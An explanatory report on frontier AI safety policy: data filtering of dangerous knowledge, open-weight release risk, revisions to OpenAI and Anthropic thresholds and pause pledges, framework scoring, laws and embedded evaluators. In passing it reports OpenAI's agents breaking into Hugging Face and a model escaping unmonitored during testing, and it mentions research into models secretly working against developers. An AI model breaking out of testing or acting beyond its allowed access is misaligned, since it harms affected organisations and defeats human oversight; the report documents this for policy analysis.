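O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology, though they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) reduced the loss of ability in neighbouring subjects by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

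The largest of these models had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was only about 1/30. The token-filtered model did no better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and its scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest open models are now more than a thousand times bigger than the largest one tested.

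Filtering has to be thorough to work. OpenAI cut several biology data sets for gpt-oss by about half, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut. A model can also learn from the few dangerous texts that a filter misses because they were mislabelled. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes training the model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in one set of parameters, which the developer then erases. In its experiments, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did.

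Filtering also suits some abilities better than others. Knowledge of how to grow a virus comes from a small share of texts, but cybersecurity attackers and defenders learn mostly from the same texts.

### Giving the missing text back

A model can use information it never learned if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on dual-use biology and, with each question, gave the models the abstract of a paper containing the answer. The models trained on filtered data then did well. Circuit breaking, a later stage of training that scrambles how a model processes dangerous subjects, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the attackers both trained the model further and supplied the text.

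O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could also read it without the model, so the model would add little. That is true for looking up a fact, but less so for a beginner who has a failed experiment and a hundred papers and needs someone to work out which paper matters. In their test, the model had to find an answer in an abstract, which is much easier, so the test doesn't show whether a filtered model could pick out the paper the beginner needs. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly compared how well large models with and without the background knowledge use search.

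### Does one more open model matter?

OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss rests on the argument that publishing a model adds little risk if attackers can already download an equally capable one, while honest users gain a tool they can study and adapt. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face, for example, had just used open models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on closed Claude models had blocked its reverse engineering.

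The argument is sound for a single release but poor as a general rule, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to 3 points higher than the best open one. If eight developers do so in turn, the best open score can rise by 24 points, although no release added more than 3. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend judging absolute risk as well, so that a series of small steps can't bring open models to High or Critical unnoticed.

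A fixed limit on how capable a model can be after hostile training would prevent this, but only for developers that accept it. Once one developer has published a model above the limit, holding back a similar model protects very few people, so the limit matters most for whoever would cross it first.

### How much time a closed model's safeguards buy

Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that a dangerous ability in a closed model is a sign that open models will soon have it too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* quotes his example of DeepSeek, which roughly matched o1 about four months after OpenAI previewed it.

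Newer estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months as of October. The table adds these lags to the dates when developers applied new safeguards. The last column doubles the lags because *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show.

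| Closed model and reason for its safeguards | Date | Equal open model expected | If the lag is twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, known biological weapons | May 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | August–September 2026 | February–April 2027 |
| Fable 5, advanced biology | June 2026 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | September 2026 | March–April 2027 | September–November 2027 |

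These dates are rough, since an average over many tests may not hold for one dangerous ability. But even on the slower estimate, models about as capable as Opus 4 have been free to download since early 2026. RAND's team also found that the open models it tested were quite comparable to frontier ones. Opus 4's safeguards therefore delayed access to that level of help by between four and eight months, and probably no longer keep it from anyone who can run a large open model.

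Whether a delay that long is worthwhile depends on what others do with it. In cybersecurity, defenders can use it to fix flaws, as Anthropic intended with Project Glasswing. In biology, RAND recommends screening DNA orders, detecting misuse early, and preparing to respond to an attack and trace who did it. These measures work whichever model an attacker has used, but most take longer than eight months to build.

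### What open-weight developers did in 2026

Few developers of open models have tested for hostile training. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria for evaluating such models, and most met none. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open model except gpt-oss whose developer had reported a hostile-training test before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that nobody has set risk thresholds specifically for open models. It argues that open models need a different safety margin because developers can add almost no protection after release.

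The Chinese company Moonshot took more precautions than most developers. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that it removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without such measures scored 90.5%. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, so customers could use the model on Moonshot's servers before then. A delay like this gives a developer a last chance to discover a problem while it can still withdraw the model.

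The reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the scores. They also come from two versions that Moonshot trained itself, so they don't show how much hacking ability an attacker could restore with further training.

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the rule would allow an open model that has no working safeguards and is almost as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has rated Critical.

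## Can a developer change the rule once a model reaches it?

Moonshot wrote the rule it applies to its open models, and the other developers wrote theirs too. A company that writes a rule can also rewrite it. These are the main changes to the link between a model's abilities and its safeguards:

| Date | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's condition for release | A score of medium or below with safeguards on | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
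| May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 protection against theft by insiders | Left out only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's pledge to pause | No training or release without measures that keep risk acceptable | A duty to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | Substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes (March 2025 wording) | Substituting for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need |
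| July 2026 | Anthropic's threshold for AI research | Fully automating entry-level research (the lower of two thresholds in March 2025) | Replacing the company's whole research staff, or doubling the pace of AI progress |

### Two levels instead of four

OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025, saying that they "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework. But in the 2023 version, medium was the highest level at which a model could be released. Since the change, a model with High capability keeps that rating regardless of its safeguards, which OpenAI judges separately.

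Even AI Lab Watch, otherwise critical of the new framework, thought it showed clearer thinking about how evaluations and safeguards fit together. But the new framework replaced a claim that outsiders could test with one that is much harder to disprove. To rate a protected model medium under the old framework, OpenAI had to claim that the model gave meaningful help only to experts. Under the new one, it has to claim that the risk has been "sufficiently" minimised.

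In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, arguing that many of the problems it poses need a response from society as a whole. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, replies that no such response could cope with the persuasive ability described in the 2023 Critical level, and that a developer should measure a risk long before it becomes a problem.

### If a rival releases first

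The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements only if:

- it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
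- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Both the clause and publishing weights are defended on the grounds that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. The danger is that safeguards could fall a long way. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attacks and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 50% and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer with the same clause could then choose 45%, and the least careful company would set the standard for everyone.

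The condition about overall risk should prevent this, since a second weakly protected model gives attackers another model to exploit. But OpenAI itself assesses that risk. Its Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models in ordinary release decisions, where the clause's conditions don't apply.

If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay until it has.

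### The pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise in its policy that it would "not train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* reports. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, requires a delay in two situations. In one, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched their protection.

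Neither situation covers the case where a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. A model also counts as "highly capable" only if it is over the threshold for automated AI research, so one that could help design a pandemic weapon but couldn't automate research would trigger neither duty. Anthropic still promises safeguards for such a model, but doesn't promise to stop if they prove inadequate. A revision in April clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

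Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Gizmodo.

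Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, from the research group AI Now Institute, quotes the institute's Heidy Khlaaf as saying Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". GovAI was more sympathetic. It thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

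The pledge was also meant to make companies move urgently on safeguards, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. If a company can't train its next model until the safeguards are ready, the whole company has a reason to finish them. Version 3 of the policy relies instead on a public roadmap of goals. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it can't meet it.

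Version 3 also introduced the regular risk reports, which have been useful. thezvi was sceptical of them at first but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming information that it did not have to reveal.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for training than for release. A company that stops training may fall behind permanently, whereas one that adds a classifier to a finished model loses some customers and some computing power. Anthropic kept its specific promises about classifiers but gave up the guarantee that it would stop if they weren't enough.

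OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic said its decision was unrelated to any safety incident. So companies can pause despite competition, but each of these two chose when to start and resume.

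### Thresholds that moved as models came closer

Anthropic's early changes were small. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because it had found that the shorter one led to rushed tests, which is a sensible reason.

Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security in May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. It argued that the main threat was large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to allow than theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Having few such employees makes insider theft less likely but no less serious, because one employee who copied and published the weights would give everyone an unprotected model.

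The change to the novel-weapons threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic revised it on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5 and reported that the model was close to but below the threshold. The only explanation in the changelog is that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

A model could give the substantial help described in the March 2025 wording without replacing a scarce specialist. Anthropic expected Mythos 5 to materially increase a well-resourced team's chances of success, so it might have reached the older threshold, although the two versions also describe different attackers. Nothing shows that Anthropic changed the wording to keep the model below the threshold, and it added safeguards anyway. But its explanation was too brief for outsiders to rule this out. Assessing Mythos 5 under both wordings would have helped them judge whether the change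 affected the result.

Anthropic raised its threshold for AI research while it was struggling to show that its models were below it. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research, but said this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, in version 3 of its policy, it dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The lower threshold had mainly required Anthropic to argue that the model's own goals posed no serious danger. Much of that duty survives, because version 3 calls for a similar argument about any AI system with enough access to commit sabotage.

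Anthropic clarified the higher threshold in April and revised it again in July. Suppose AI has been progressing at 10 units a year, and growth in computing power then slows, so that people working alone would manage only 4. With AI doing much of the research, progress stays at 10. AI has more than doubled what people alone would achieve, but this doesn't meet the threshold as worded in July, because overall progress is no faster than before.

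Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress may continue at the same rate. This is a reasonable definition of self-improvement, but the threshold also determines when the duties to delay apply and when a heavily redacted risk report needs outside review. In the example, AI contributes 6 of the 10 units and neither requirement applies yet.

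A policy can also leave out the ability that matters most at the time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that cyber capability accounts for more of the changes in Anthropic's report than anything else, although the company's policy has no cyber threshold.

### A standard written after the model arrived

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. It announced a rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Much of the existing framework dated back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 28 September, four weeks after finding that Astra was Critical, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

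The new practices were stricter than the old ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the 2025 framework applied most of its safeguards at release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

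Changing a rule after a model reaches it can therefore improve safety. But OpenAI wrote its standard for Critical models when it already had such a model to release and knew what that model's safeguards could do. A company in that position has a strong incentive to choose a standard it can meet.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives the reasoning, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI developers manage risk.

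Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The table compares the median company with an imaginary one that adopted the best practice found at any company for each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment, including safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
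| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The link between thresholds and safeguards falls mainly under analysis and evaluation, the area with the lowest combined score. Stelling and colleagues expect a company to state the most risk it will accept, then set thresholds in pairs. Each pair has one threshold for how dangerous the model is and another for how well the safeguards must work once the model reaches the first. Tern, the fictional company, could pair a success rate in its student trial with 300 hours of red-teaming in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak. It would then have to show why safeguards that withstand 300 hours of testing would keep the risk below its limit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, so none had a firm basis for showing this.

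The study scores what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and it measures whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. The scores are also low partly because the study compares the companies with industries that have managed risk for decades. The gap between 18% and 54% is stronger evidence, because the median company could triple its score by copying practices its competitors already use.

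Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that several measured risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. Their study predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to publish its rule, to follow the rule it has published, or to meet a standard set by somebody else. Suppose Tern's published rule requires 300 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. If the law only requires publication, Tern can legally release a model after 200 hours. If the law also requires Tern to follow its rule, that release is a violation unless Tern first changes the 300 to 200. Of the three requirements, only a minimum set by somebody else prevents Tern from lowering the number this way.

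California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework, and they face fines of up to $1 million each time they violate that framework. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This favours vague rules, because a company that promises "sufficient" testing can nearly always claim to have done enough, which it couldn't do if it had promised 300 hours of testing and fallen short.

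OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, the company publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them. It could therefore change a rule, release a model under the new version, and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, which is better but still doesn't guarantee outsiders time to object.

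New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on safety frameworks that large developers write themselves, as California's law does. Illinois has turned to audits. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own rule, but can't do much about a weak rule unless the law also sets a standard to audit against.

The EU comes closest to setting an outside standard. The AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by signing the Code. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk.

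OpenAI's document suggests that these laws have affected which risks OpenAI covers more than where it sets its thresholds. The document includes harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the persuasion risk OpenAI had stopped tracking, but it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no detailed tiers for it. It also covers incidents with more than 50 deaths, whereas OpenAI's own framework starts at thousands. But its upper two tiers for biology and cybersecurity are defined in nearly the same way as High and Critical in that framework, and OpenAI still judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

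Courts may clarify some of this, since California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in the alignment tests run after training, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models while they train.

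The terms give Apollo's evaluators more independence than a typical contractor has. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

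thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators don't get employee-level access. ITPro reports that they get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. That supports thezvi's reading. An employee can come across a problem nobody thought to ask about, while an evaluator with access to selected material depends more on having chosen the right questions.

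The first phase also focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Its announced tasks don't include checking whether OpenAI has correctly placed a model below a biology threshold, or whether its classifiers are strong enough for public use. An evaluator could check both, and could also report whether a company changed a threshold after seeing a model's results.

### Thresholds that no single company controls

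By 1 December 2026, OpenAI was proposing thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that careful developers don't lose out to careless ones. Anthropic cited the same problem when it dropped its pledge to pause.

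OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would be a poor basis for choosing safeguards against misuse, because two models could predict text equally well but differ greatly in how well they write exploits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal would combine perplexity with other evaluations, but it doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would play.
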